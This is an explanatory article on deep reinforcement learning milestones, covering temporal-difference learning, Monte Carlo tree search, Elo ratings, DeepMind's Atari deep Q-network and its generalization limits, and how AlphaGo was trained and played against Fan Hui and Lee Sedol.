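# AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the deep reinforcement learning milestones: how they worked and how they changed expectations about AI

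## Reinforcement learning, self-play and playing strength: the terms

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns by trial and error and stores what it learns in a neural network. Between 2013 and 2019 two laboratories, DeepMind (a London company that Google bought in 2014) and OpenAI (founded in San Francisco in 2015), used it to build a series of game-playing programs. The best known, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, in a match in Seoul in March 2016. Other programs learned to play Atari video games, chess, shogi, StarCraft II and Dota 2, and some did so without studying human games. Many researchers had expected a program of AlphaGo's strength to take years longer, and the results influenced forecasts of AI progress, government policy and arguments about the dangers of advanced AI.

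### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment. In the basic version described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent observes a state, such as a board position, and chooses an action, such as a legal move, which leads to a new state. The agent also receives numerical rewards. In Go the reward is zero until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss; in an Atari game the agent can receive a reward whenever the score changes. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in total. Theorists call the set-up a Markov decision process when the next state depends only on the current state and action. In StarCraft II the player sees only part of the map, so the agent has to act on an incomplete observation of the state.

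In supervised learning, by contrast, the trainer supplies the right answer for every example. A reward carries less information because it measures how well things went without identifying the better action, and it may come long after the action that earned it. A Go player who loses after 250 moves gets one number for all of them.

The discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, determines how much distant rewards count. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an immediate one. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives an equivalent interpretation, in which the agent has a 1−γ chance at every step of entering a state where rewards stop for good. At γ = 0.99, the agent plans as if the game will last another 100 steps on average. Go needs no discounting because the game ends and only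 the result matters.

A policy gives the probability of each action in a given state. A value function gives the reward an agent can expect from a state onwards if it keeps following a given policy. In Go, the policy proposes moves and the value function estimates who is winning. When the rules are known, a program can choose moves using only a value function, by evaluating the position after each legal move and playing the move that leads to the best one. A policy on its own does not estimate who is winning.

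For a very small game, the policy and the value function could both be tables with a row for each state. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, which is too many for a table, and nearly every position the agent sees after the opening is new to it. A neural network is used instead. It is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes the position as input and returns move probabilities or a value. Each correction to the weights also shifts the output for similar positions, so the network can give a sensible estimate for a position it has not been trained on. However, a correction for one position can make the estimate for another worse, and mathematical guarantees that hold for tables often no longer apply.

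### One correction by hand

Suppose a game has two states where the player acts, Start and Middle. At Start, the player can quit for a reward of 0.3 or go on to Middle for no reward. At Middle, the only move gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. In this example, γ = 0.9 and the agent begins with a value of 0 for both states.

An agent that always took the option it currently rated best would quit every time, because quitting is worth 0.3 and going on looks worth 0.9 × 0 = 0. It would never find the larger reward. Reinforcement learning therefore needs exploration, which means deliberately trying some actions that look worse.

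Suppose, then, that the agent explores, reaches Middle and collects 1. A standard correction is

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of next state − old value),

where α, the step size, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The quantity in brackets is the error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. With α = 0.5, and a value of 0 for the finished game, Middle goes from 0 to 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. That one reward changes the best choice at Start, because going on is now worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, more than the 0.3 for quitting. On the second play the value of Start moves as well, from 0 to 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, although no reward has ever arrived on the step from Start to Middle. Repeated often enough, the corrections settle at 1 for Middle and 0.9 for Start.

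This method is temporal-difference learning, first treated formally in Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). One advantage he stressed is that the training examples come directly from the sequence of experience, without a special supervisor. The main alternative is the Monte Carlo estimate, which waits until the game ends and then corrects the value of every state visited towards the result. In the little game, it would have moved Start to 0.45 after the first play. The temporal-difference estimate doesn't need complete games, as *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, but it relies on other estimates, which may be wrong.

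Board games require an opponent. In self-play, the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it always has an opponent that is neither hopelessly stronger nor hopelessly weaker. The idea is much older than AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, traces it through checkers programs of the 1960s to Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network in the 1990s and reached a very high standard at backgammon.

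### Why games, and why Go

Games suited this research because they have exact rules, indisputable results and human champions to measure against. Computers can also play them very fast. In one stage of its training, AlphaGo played 1.28 million games in a day (10,000 batches of 128), which would take a person playing three a day more than a thousand years. A win in a game is limited evidence of what a program could do elsewhere, since few jobs outside games come with an agreed score and a simulator.

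Chess had been the standard test until May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. It used alpha–beta search, which looks ahead through moves and replies and skips any line that cannot change the decision. It scored the position at the end of each line with a formula that its engineers had written with help from strong players.

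This method did not work well for Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Silver and colleagues estimated that Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 moves per game, against 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^123 in chess. Both are far too many to search exhaustively, so the size of the tree cannot fully explain why Go was harder for computers.

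The deeper problem was scoring positions. A chess program can stop after a dozen moves, count a queen as nine pawns, add some terms for king safety and pawn structure, and have a usable estimate. Go stones are all alike, and most stay where they are. A stone's value depends on whether its group survives, which can depend on a fight that starts a hundred moves later elsewhere on the board. Nobody had found a formula that captured this, and alpha–beta search, which had produced superhuman programs in chess, checkers and othello, was not effective in Go.

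Programmers got round the missing formula for scoring unfinished Go games with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the results of finished games, and those are easy to score. From the current position the program simulates thousands of games and keeps a tree of the moves it has tried, with each move's number of visits and average result. In each simulation, the program moves down the tree by choosing the move with the highest sum of average result and a bonus for rarely visited moves. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position and plays from there to the end with quick, partly random moves, which is called a rollout. It then uses the result to update the average of every move on the path. In the common form of the rule, the bonus is c × √(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move and c sets how much the program explores.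 With c = 1, a move that has won 6 of 10 simulations scores 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10, while another move from the same position that has won 1 of 2 scores 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the program tries the second move next. As simulations accumulate, the bonuses shrink and the search concentrates on the moves with the best results. At the end, the program plays the move with the most visits.

Rollouts without a growing tree had reached only weak amateur level. The tree search dates from 2006, when Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, described it and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved that a version of it converges on perfect play given unlimited simulations. Coulom's program Crazy Stone won the small-board (9 by 9) tournament at that year's Computer Olympiad. By March 2014, Crazy Stone held a rank of 6 dan on KGS, an online Go server. AlphaGo kept the tree search but guided it with neural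 networks that suggested moves and judged positions.

### Elo, dan ranks and stones

Claims about how far a program jumped depend on how one measures strength. The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number so that the difference d between two players predicts the stronger one's expected score, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

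For d = 230, the exponent is −0.575, 10^(−0.575) is about 0.266, and 1/1.266 is 0.79, so a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The formula in the methods section of Silver and colleagues' paper has e in place of 10, which would give 64%, but the 79% they quote elsewhere in the paper requires 10. The formula with 10 can also be checked against their results. They rated AlphaGo at 2,890 on one machine and 3,140 on many machines. That gap gives the larger system an expected 81% of games between the two, and it won 77%.

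Elo ratings can be compared only within the group of players that produced them, so a 2,900 in DeepMind's Go tournament is not equivalent to a 2,900 in chess. The system also represents each player's strength with one number, which fails when A regularly beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ratings from matches between versions of a single program need particular care, because the new version may have learned to beat the old one specifically.

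Go players have an older scale. Learners count down through the kyu grades, from about 30 to 1. Stronger amateurs then count up through the dan grades, usually from 1 to 7, though some online servers go to 9. Each amateur rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, so a 3 dan can let a 1 dan place two stones on the board before the game starts and still expect to win about half the time. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. A 9 dan professional is generally no more than two or three stones stronger than a 1 dan.

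Amateur and professional players with the same dan number can differ greatly in strength. In DeepMind's tournament, Pachi, an open-source Go program ranked 2 dan amateur, had a rating of 1,298. Fan Hui, the European champion, was ranked 2 dan professional and had a rating of 2,908, which is 1,610 points higher.

Silver and colleagues equate one amateur dan with about 230 Elo points, which would put seven amateur ranks between Pachi and Fan Hui. Their tournament results suggest a smaller figure. Crazy Stone, at 6 dan, was rated 631 points above Pachi, at 2 dan, or about 158 points per rank. Four handicap stones, worth three free moves under the team's rules, raised the ratings of Crazy Stone, Zen (another commercial program) and Pachi by 597, 525 and 458 points, or 153 to 199 points per free move. This comparison is rough because the ranks may belong to other versions of the programs, but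 a conversion from Elo points to stones could easily be off by a third.

In 2013, before AlphaGo, the Go program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a 9 dan professional in his sixties, with a four-stone handicap. The next year, according to the archived Wikipedia article *Computer Go*, it lost a best-of-five match without a handicap to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6 dan amateur, though it won the first game by a point and a half.

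### The order of events

Several of the results below became public some time after they happened. For instance, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind didn't announce the win until January 2016.

| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Deep Q-network (DeepMind) | Learns seven Atari games from screen images and outscores a human expert on three |
| February 2015 | Deep Q-network | Reaches at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 Atari games |
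| October 2015 | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Beats Fan Hui 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beats Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo, later version | Beats Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | Learns without human games and beats the version that played Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero (DeepMind) | Beats leading programs at chess, shogi and Go with one learning method; the full paper follows in December 2018 |
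| August 2018 | OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | Loses two exhibition games of Dota 2 at The International, the game's main tournament |
| December 2018 | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | Beats two StarCraft II professionals 5–0 each; DeepMind announces it in January 2019 |
| April 2019 | OpenAI Five | Beats OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 |
| September 2019 | Hide-and-seek agents (OpenAI) | Learn to use boxes and ramps as tools, with rewards only for hiding and seeking |
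| October 2019 | AlphaStar | Reaches Grandmaster, the top league, on the public StarCraft II server |

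## The Atari deep Q-network, 2013–2015

In December 2013 DeepMind posted *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues). The paper described a program that had learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s with a joystick and one button. The program, named the deep Q-network (DQN), received only the picture on the screen, the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions. In February 2015 *Nature* published a second version, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, with results on 49 games.

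Most of DQN's components already existed. After TD-Gammon succeeded at backgammon, researchers tried the same method on chess, Go and checkers with less success. Mnih and colleagues describe a widespread belief that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead the program into varied positions. Theorists had also shown that Q-learning, the method DQN uses, could diverge when combined with a neural network, with its estimates growing without limit. Most researchers had therefore used simpler formulas with hand-designed features.

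### From screen to joystick

DQN learned action values because it did not know the rules of any Atari game and so could not choose moves by valuing the positions they led to. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. An agent with good action values can pick the action with the highest value without a model of the game.

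The Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours and refreshes 60 times a second. DQN shrinks each picture to an 84 by 84 grey square and stacks the last four it has processed, since a single picture of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. The stack goes into a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture to detect the same pattern anywhere on the screen. The 2013 network had two convolutional layers, then a layer of 256 units, then one output for each legal action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, so a single pass gives the values of all the actions.

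The agent chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it on the frames in between. In Space Invaders it chose on every third frame, because the lasers blink in step with a four-frame cycle and would have been invisible. This was the only setting that differed between the seven games. To explore, the agent chose all its actions at random at the start of training and 10% of them at random after the first million frames.

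After each action the program has a small record of what happened: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. It computes a target,

y = r + γ × (highest value of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error, (y − Q(s, a))². If the game has ended, the target is just r. This is a form of temporal-difference learning in which the agent assumes that it will take the best-looking action next, even if it then explores.

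During training, the team also counted every positive reward as +1 and every negative reward as −1. This let them use the same step size for games with very different scoring, but the agent could not tell a ten-point target from a thousand-point one.

### Why training can diverge, and two remedies

Suppose that in Breakout the agent moves its paddle right, a brick breaks and the reward is 1. The network's estimated value for "right" was 2.1. On the next screen the best action is "right" again, with an estimated value of 2.5. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.5 = 3.475, so the error is 3.475 − 2.1 = 1.375 and the squared error is about 1.89.

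The correction to the weights is easier to follow if the last layer has two inputs instead of 256. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0.5 for the first screen and 1.25 and 0.5 for the next. The weights for "right" are 1.6 and 1, so its value is 1.6 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.1 on the first screen and 1.6 × 1.25 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 on the next, as above. Training changes each weight by step size × error × input. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.7375 and 1.06875, and the value of "right" on the first screen rises from 2.1 to 2.27, an eighth of the way to the target.

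The same weights also determine the value of the next screen, so the update raises that value from 2.5 to 2.71 and the target to 3.68. The estimate has risen by 0.17 but the target by 0.20, so the error grows to 1.41. If the program kept training on this one step, the error would be ten times its original size after 100 updates.

The 2015 version computes its targets with a second copy of the network, called the target network. The copy's weights stay fixed for 10,000 updates, and then the program replaces them with the current ones. In the example, the target would stay at 3.475 and each update would close an eighth of the remaining gap. When the program replaced the weights, the target would jump to 5.11 and open a gap of 1.63, so a target network alone would slow the divergence in this example but not stop it.

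The example lacks experience of the next screen. If the agent usually loses the ball soon afterwards, training on that experience lowers the value of the next screen, and the first target falls with it. Experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin had used in the early 1990s, supplies the missing experience. The program stores its most recent million steps and, at each update, trains on 32 of them drawn at random. Successive screens are nearly identical, so training on them in order would push the weights repeatedly in one direction. Mnih and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which an agent that currently favours moving left collects experience mostly from the left of the screen and so learns mostly about that side. A memory that covers many past policies dampens this loop. Replay also lets the program use each step more than once.

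The *Nature* paper tested the two remedies by removing them. In Breakout, the full agent averaged 316.8 points. Without the target network it averaged 240.7, without replay 10.2, and with neither 3.2. In Seaquest, a submarine game, removing either one cut the score by roughly two-thirds. The method still had no proof of convergence; the 2013 paper reported only that training had not diverged in any of its experiments.

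### What it scored

The last column of this table is calculated from the 2013 scores, on a scale where random play is 0 and the human expert is 100. This became the usual scale for Atari results.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
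| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the human expert, who had practised each game for about two hours, on three games. Mnih and colleagues called its play on Beam Rider "close to human performance", which is generous for a human-normalized score of 53%. They claimed the best results of any learning method on six of the seven games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, misreports this as human-level play on six.

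For the 2015 paper, the team used the same network design and settings on all 49 games. They had chosen the settings by informal search on five of the games, so the other 44 were a fair test of whether the method would carry over. *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's announcement of the paper (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), reports that DQN outscored earlier learning methods on 43 games. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks.

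The "human level" in the title meant 75% of a professional tester's score on the scale above, and DQN reached it on 29 games. It outscored the tester on 23 games (47%), according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It trained on each game for 50 million steps of four frames each, about 38 days of continuous play.

On Montezuma's Revenge, DQN scored 0, the same as random play, against 4,367 for the human tester. The player guides an explorer through an underground temple and scores no points in the first room until the explorer has climbed down ladders, jumped over a skull and reached a key. If that took ten exact choices in a row from the 18 possible actions, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The real odds are different because the route is longer and many variations of it work. DQN never found the reward in training, so its targets contained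 no information about which actions were good.

Researchers call this a sparse-reward problem. Hosu and Rebedea (2016) got around it in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* by starting training games from positions a human player had reached. Scores improved substantially on Montezuma's Revenge and on Private Eye, another game with rare rewards, which suggests that DQN's main difficulty was finding the rewards.

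### One method, 49 networks

Kumaran and Hassabis called the work the "first demonstration of a general purpose learning agent" that could learn a wide range of tasks directly from pixels. They hoped the technology would lead to products that could plan a backpacking trip through Europe, and to discoveries in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics.

The learning method was general, but the team trained a separate network from scratch on each game, which produced 49 sets of weights. The network that played Breakout could not play Pong. Some accounts are still unclear about this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Mnih and colleagues as training "a single convolutional neural network" to play 49 games, but the 49 networks shared a design, not weights.

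In March 2016, at the height of publicity about deep reinforcement learning, the AI policy and forecasting researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that progress had largely been in "general approaches for building narrow systems". He argued that this does not imply much progress towards general systems, which would have to carry what they learn from one task to another.

The 49 separate successes are therefore good evidence that an engineer with a simulator and a score can often train a competent player without designing a new method, but they are little evidence of how well a machine would handle a new task using only what it already knows.

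### Practice time and altered games

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) closely examined Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping across moving ice floes. DQN played for 924 hours, almost 500 times the two hours a human tester had, and reached less than 10% of the tester's score. By 2016, improved versions of DQN had reached 83% and 96%, but they also learned slowly. One was below 3.5% after two hours and at 19% after 116.

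Two of the paper's authors then tried Frostbite themselves. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, each scored above 6,700 in a session within 20 minutes, against the tester's average of 4,335. The experiment was informal and both players knew what they wanted to show, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

A reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience to a new game and DQN starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point: people never start from scratch, and machines that learn like people would need prior knowledge too. The objection does limit what the 500-fold figure measures, because the figure combines the efficiency of the learning rule with the value of everything a person already knows about jumping, falling and ice, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

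Lake and colleagues also predicted that changing the colours of objects, or the goal of the game, would ruin DQN's performance unless it was retrained. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tried this kind of change in Breakout with A3C, a 2016 successor to DQN from DeepMind that learns from many copies of a game at once. After training on the standard game, A3C averaged 0.60 points when they moved the paddle up a few pixels. Their own system, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects, averaged 41.42.

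This result is weak evidence that deep reinforcement learning agents are brittle, though people often cite it as proof. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, and the paper gives no score for it on standard Breakout, so readers cannot tell how much its score fell when the paddle was moved. The rival system also received a description of the objects on the screen. When A3C received the same information, its score with the moved paddle rose to 11.10.

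Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, ran a better test using the alternative modes that designers had built into Atari games for variety. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of each of four games, then measured its score in other modes. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road and scores a point each time it reaches the other side. DQN scored 31.4 in the default mode. In a mode with identical graphics, where some cars speed up and slow down, the same network scored 15.8, while a network trained in that mode scored 29.9.

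With buses and faster traffic, DQN scored 0.2. The best single action, presumably holding the joystick up throughout, scored 5.0 in that mode. DQN had not learned the simple idea of going up while avoiding cars. Its scores in the harder modes rose early in training, then fell as it overfitted, adapting more closely to the default traffic. In Hero, a maze game, DQN could reach level 3 or 4 from the start but did badly when a game began at level 5, although that level has few new features. Farebrother and colleagues suspected that it had memorised routes.

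Two standard remedies for overfitting, which discourage a network from relying on a few units or very large weights, raised the score in the bus mode from 0.2 to 5.8 but lowered it in the altered Breakout. They helped more when the network could continue training in the new mode. After another 50 million frames in the bus mode, the network scored 25.4, compared with 7.5 for one trained only in that mode for 100 million frames. DQN's weights therefore contained knowledge that transferred, but using it took a great deal of further play.

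Later agents have the same weakness. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents built with several algorithms and network designs on simplified versions of the Atari games those agents had trained on. The agents' scores fell sharply, while people's did not.

### Forecasting the scores

Atari scores gave forecasters a single number measured the same way every few months, which was rare in AI. In spring 2016 Brundage plotted the best average scores across the games and extended the trend by eye. He expected the median game to reach 190–250% of the tester's score by the end of the year. In January 2017 he judged that forecast about right, since two new DeepMind results were near the bottom and top of his range. A year later he put the best median for 2016 at about 150%, below his range, for an agent that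 used the same settings for every game, and at 250% for an agent with settings tuned separately for each game.

Brundage attached probabilities to his forecasts for the end of 2017. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored them with help from Marc Bellemare, one of the creators of the Atari test suite.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best median score of 300–500% | 80% | True (434%) |
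| Best median score of 400–500% | 60% | True (434%) |
| Best mean score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True |
| Over 120% of the tester's score on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False |
| A3C's score with 5% as much data | 70% | True |

The 434% came from Ape-X, an agent that used far more computing power and gameplay than earlier ones. Rainbow, the best comparable agent using ordinary resources, reached 223%. Bellemare thought that the first three forecasts would have failed at equal computing power, and that the results partly reflected how much hardware researchers could obtain.

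A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Brundage scored 0.22 on all his 2017 forecasts. His five Atari forecasts alone score 0.19, or 0.39 if the first three count as false. The trend line predicted the game scores well only because it did not specify how much hardware they would take. It also missed Montezuma's Revenge, where progress depended on a better way of exploring.

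### Atari after 2017

In March 2020, DeepMind announced an agent that beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual test suite. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020, *Agent57*) trained one network to represent a family of policies, from very exploratory to purely reward-seeking, and used a mechanism that learned which policy to use at each stage of training. The exploratory policies helped with the games with rare rewards, where DQN had failed. Agent57 still trained separately on each game.

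AI researchers had expected this to happen later. In a 2016 survey, the median estimate was a 10% chance that AI could master "all Atari games" by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026, according to *Atari early* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. The group thought the task was more likely than not already feasible. "All Atari games" could include more than the 57 in the benchmark, so the forecast was at most several years too late.

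Agent57 used experience extremely inefficiently. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports its scores after 90 billion frames per game, which is more than 47 years of play. After a billion frames, it still scored only −8.57 at Surround, a two-player game with scores from −10 to 10. MEME, the agent introduced in the 2022 paper, scored 9.64 after 200 million frames, the amount the original DQN had used. Agent57 did better on Alien, a maze game, where it ended its full training with about 253,000 points, against 84,000 for MEME after a billion frames. EfficientZero (2021) needed even less experience than MEME, passing the median human score on a 26-game subset after two hours of play per game. It later became evidence in the dispute over how abruptly AI can improve.

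Until recently, people wrote the learning rules for these agents, including DQN's formula for the target. In October 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* in *Nature*. They used a second network to produce the targets and adjusted it over the training of many agents, so that agents learning from its targets scored higher. The resulting rule beat every existing one on the Atari benchmark. The team had developed it on those same games, so a stronger test was its performance on benchmarks that had played no part in its discovery, where it also outperformed several leading hand-written algorithms.

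## How AlphaGo worked and what happened against Lee Sedol

The rules of Go are easy to program, so DeepMind's Go team, unlike its Atari team, could build a program that looks ahead. AlphaGo's neural networks picked out moves worth examining and judged the positions they led to, two things earlier tree-search programs did badly. The paper by Silver and colleagues describes the October 2015 version. The program that played Lee Sedol five months later used a similar approach but had trained for longer.

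### Training the networks

The team began with 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS server between players ranked 6 to 9 dan. A policy network with 13 layers took a position and returned a probability for every legal move. Training raised the probability of the move the human had played, and took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). On a million positions held back for testing, the most accurate network's first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

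In matches, AlphaGo used a smaller, faster network than its most accurate one. The most accurate network took 55 milliseconds per position because it was larger and averaged its answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. The chosen network took 5 milliseconds and was 55.4% accurate. The slower network won 69% of games when the two played without looking ahead, but only 5% when each guided AlphaGo's search, because its search could examine far fewer positions.

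Five milliseconds per move is far too slow for rollouts, the quick games that the search plays out to the end. The team therefore trained a much simpler rollout policy on 8 million positions from Tygem, another Go server. This policy adds up weights for small patterns of stones near the move. It matched the human move only 24.2% of the time but chose a move in 2 microseconds.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. For a day, a copy of the policy network played against opponents drawn at random from its own earlier versions, since training against only the latest version could have taught it to beat that version and little else. After each batch of games, the program changed the weights in the direction

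(gradient of log p(a|s)) × z,

where p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the move it played and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every move in a won game becomes more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. This rewards bad moves that happen to occur in won games, but over enough games bad moves turn up more often in losses. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search it also won 85% against Pachi, which was running 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11%.

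The value network, which was trained last, takes a position and predicts the winner on a scale from −1 to +1. Training it on the human games failed because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result, so the network memorised games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games by self-play and took one position from each. To vary the positions, the human-imitating network played the opening moves, the program made one random legal move, and the stronger network finished the game. The error was now 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer memorising. A single evaluation came close to the accuracy of rollouts played by the strong policy network, with 15,000 times less computation.

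### One step of the search

In every position in its tree, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result, between −1 and +1, of the simulations that have gone through the move. P is the prior, the probability the policy network gives the move. N and n again count visits to the position and to the move, and c was 5 in the match with Fan Hui. The older formula gave the same bonus to moves visited equally often, but this one gives a larger bonus to those with a higher P.

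Suppose a position has three candidate moves and 1,600 visits, so that √N = 40.

| Move | Q | Prior P | Visits n | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 999 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.29 | 591 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The next simulation goes through C, although the policy network considers it a one-in-a-hundred move. To see where C's Q comes from, suppose the value network rates the position after C as even, at 0, and 6 of the 10 rollouts from there ended in wins, an average of 0.2. AlphaGo combines the two as

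(1 − λ) × value network + λ × rollouts,

with λ = 0.5, which gives 0.1. If the new rollout also ends in a win, C's Q rises to 0.14 and its sum to 0.30, so the search tries C again. If it ends in a loss, the sum drops to 0.21 and the search returns to A.

Once a move has more than 40 visits, the program adds the position after it to the tree, runs the policy network there and starts comparing replies. It resigns if its estimated chance of winning falls below 10%.

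The priors came from the network that imitates people. The stronger network, trained by reinforcement learning, supplied worse priors, presumably because human players consider a range of good moves while the stronger network concentrates on one. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed to the finished program only through the value network, which learned from the stronger network's games.

### Hand-built parts, hardware and ablations

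AlphaGo's networks learned from games, but people still designed a good deal of the system by hand. The policy network's input was 48 grids of numbers, which encoded the positions of the stones and features such as how many empty points each chain of stones touched, how many stones a move would capture and whether a ladder (a long diagonal chase) would succeed. With only four grids, essentially the stones alone, the network's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.6%, and AlphaGo with that network won 15% of its games against the match version. The team also wrote some of the rollout features and the rules for using the clock, but did not give AlphaGo an opening book.

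The single-machine version ran on 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and the distributed version on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The distributed version had about 22 times as many GPUs and was rated 250 points higher. On a single machine, going from one GPU to two added 557 points, but going from four to eight added only 40. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Even after giving Crazy Stone four handicap stones, it won 77% of their games.

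In an ablation, researchers remove parts of a system to find out how much each contributes. The versions of AlphaGo compared here all ran on the same machine. In versions without the policy network, simpler hand-built patterns supplied the priors.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
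| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 |

Crazy Stone, the strongest rival, was rated 1,929. Removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, the smallest drop of the three, even though evaluating positions had been the main obstacle in computer Go. The full program still won 95% of its games against the version without a value network. The ratings are approximate. The 239-point gap between the second and third rows implies that the higher-rated version would win 80% of their games, but it won 61%.

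### Fan Hui, October 2015

From 5 to 9 October 2015, the distributed version of AlphaGo played Fan Hui two games a day. Each player had an hour plus three 30-second overtime periods in the formal games, and only the overtime periods in the informal ones. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation, and the informal games 3–2. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count toward the match result, but AlphaGo's rating against humans is based on all ten. Its rating of 3,140 is 232 points above Fan Hui's, which predicts that it would win about 79% of games, and it won eight of the ten.

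Ten games against one player are not enough to measure a program's strength precisely, and Fan Hui was well below the top players. Michael Redmond, a 9 dan professional who commented on the Lee match, told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo's openings against Fan Hui had been too orthodox and simple. Lee studied those games and expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but he could not know how much AlphaGo would improve by March.

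### Seoul, March 2016

The match ran from 9 to 15 March. According to *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from that week, a developer had said that AlphaGo would not change between games. If so, Lee played the same version of the program in all five games.

Lee resigned the first game. Redmond found nothing original in it and called AlphaGo's play "just plainly strong".

In the second game AlphaGo had Black, and its 37th move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, a stone placed diagonally above a white one to press it towards the edge. Players usually avoid this move so far from the edge, because the opponent gains territory underneath. Lee took 12 minutes to reply, according to a book chapter published by Manning. The move worked together with two earlier black stones that had also looked odd. Kierulf (2016) counted ten points of black territory in the area by the end, in *AlphaGo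 Don't Care*, written on the day of the game. According to the American Go E-Journal, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said afterwards that AlphaGo's estimate had been in its own favour from the middle of the game, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

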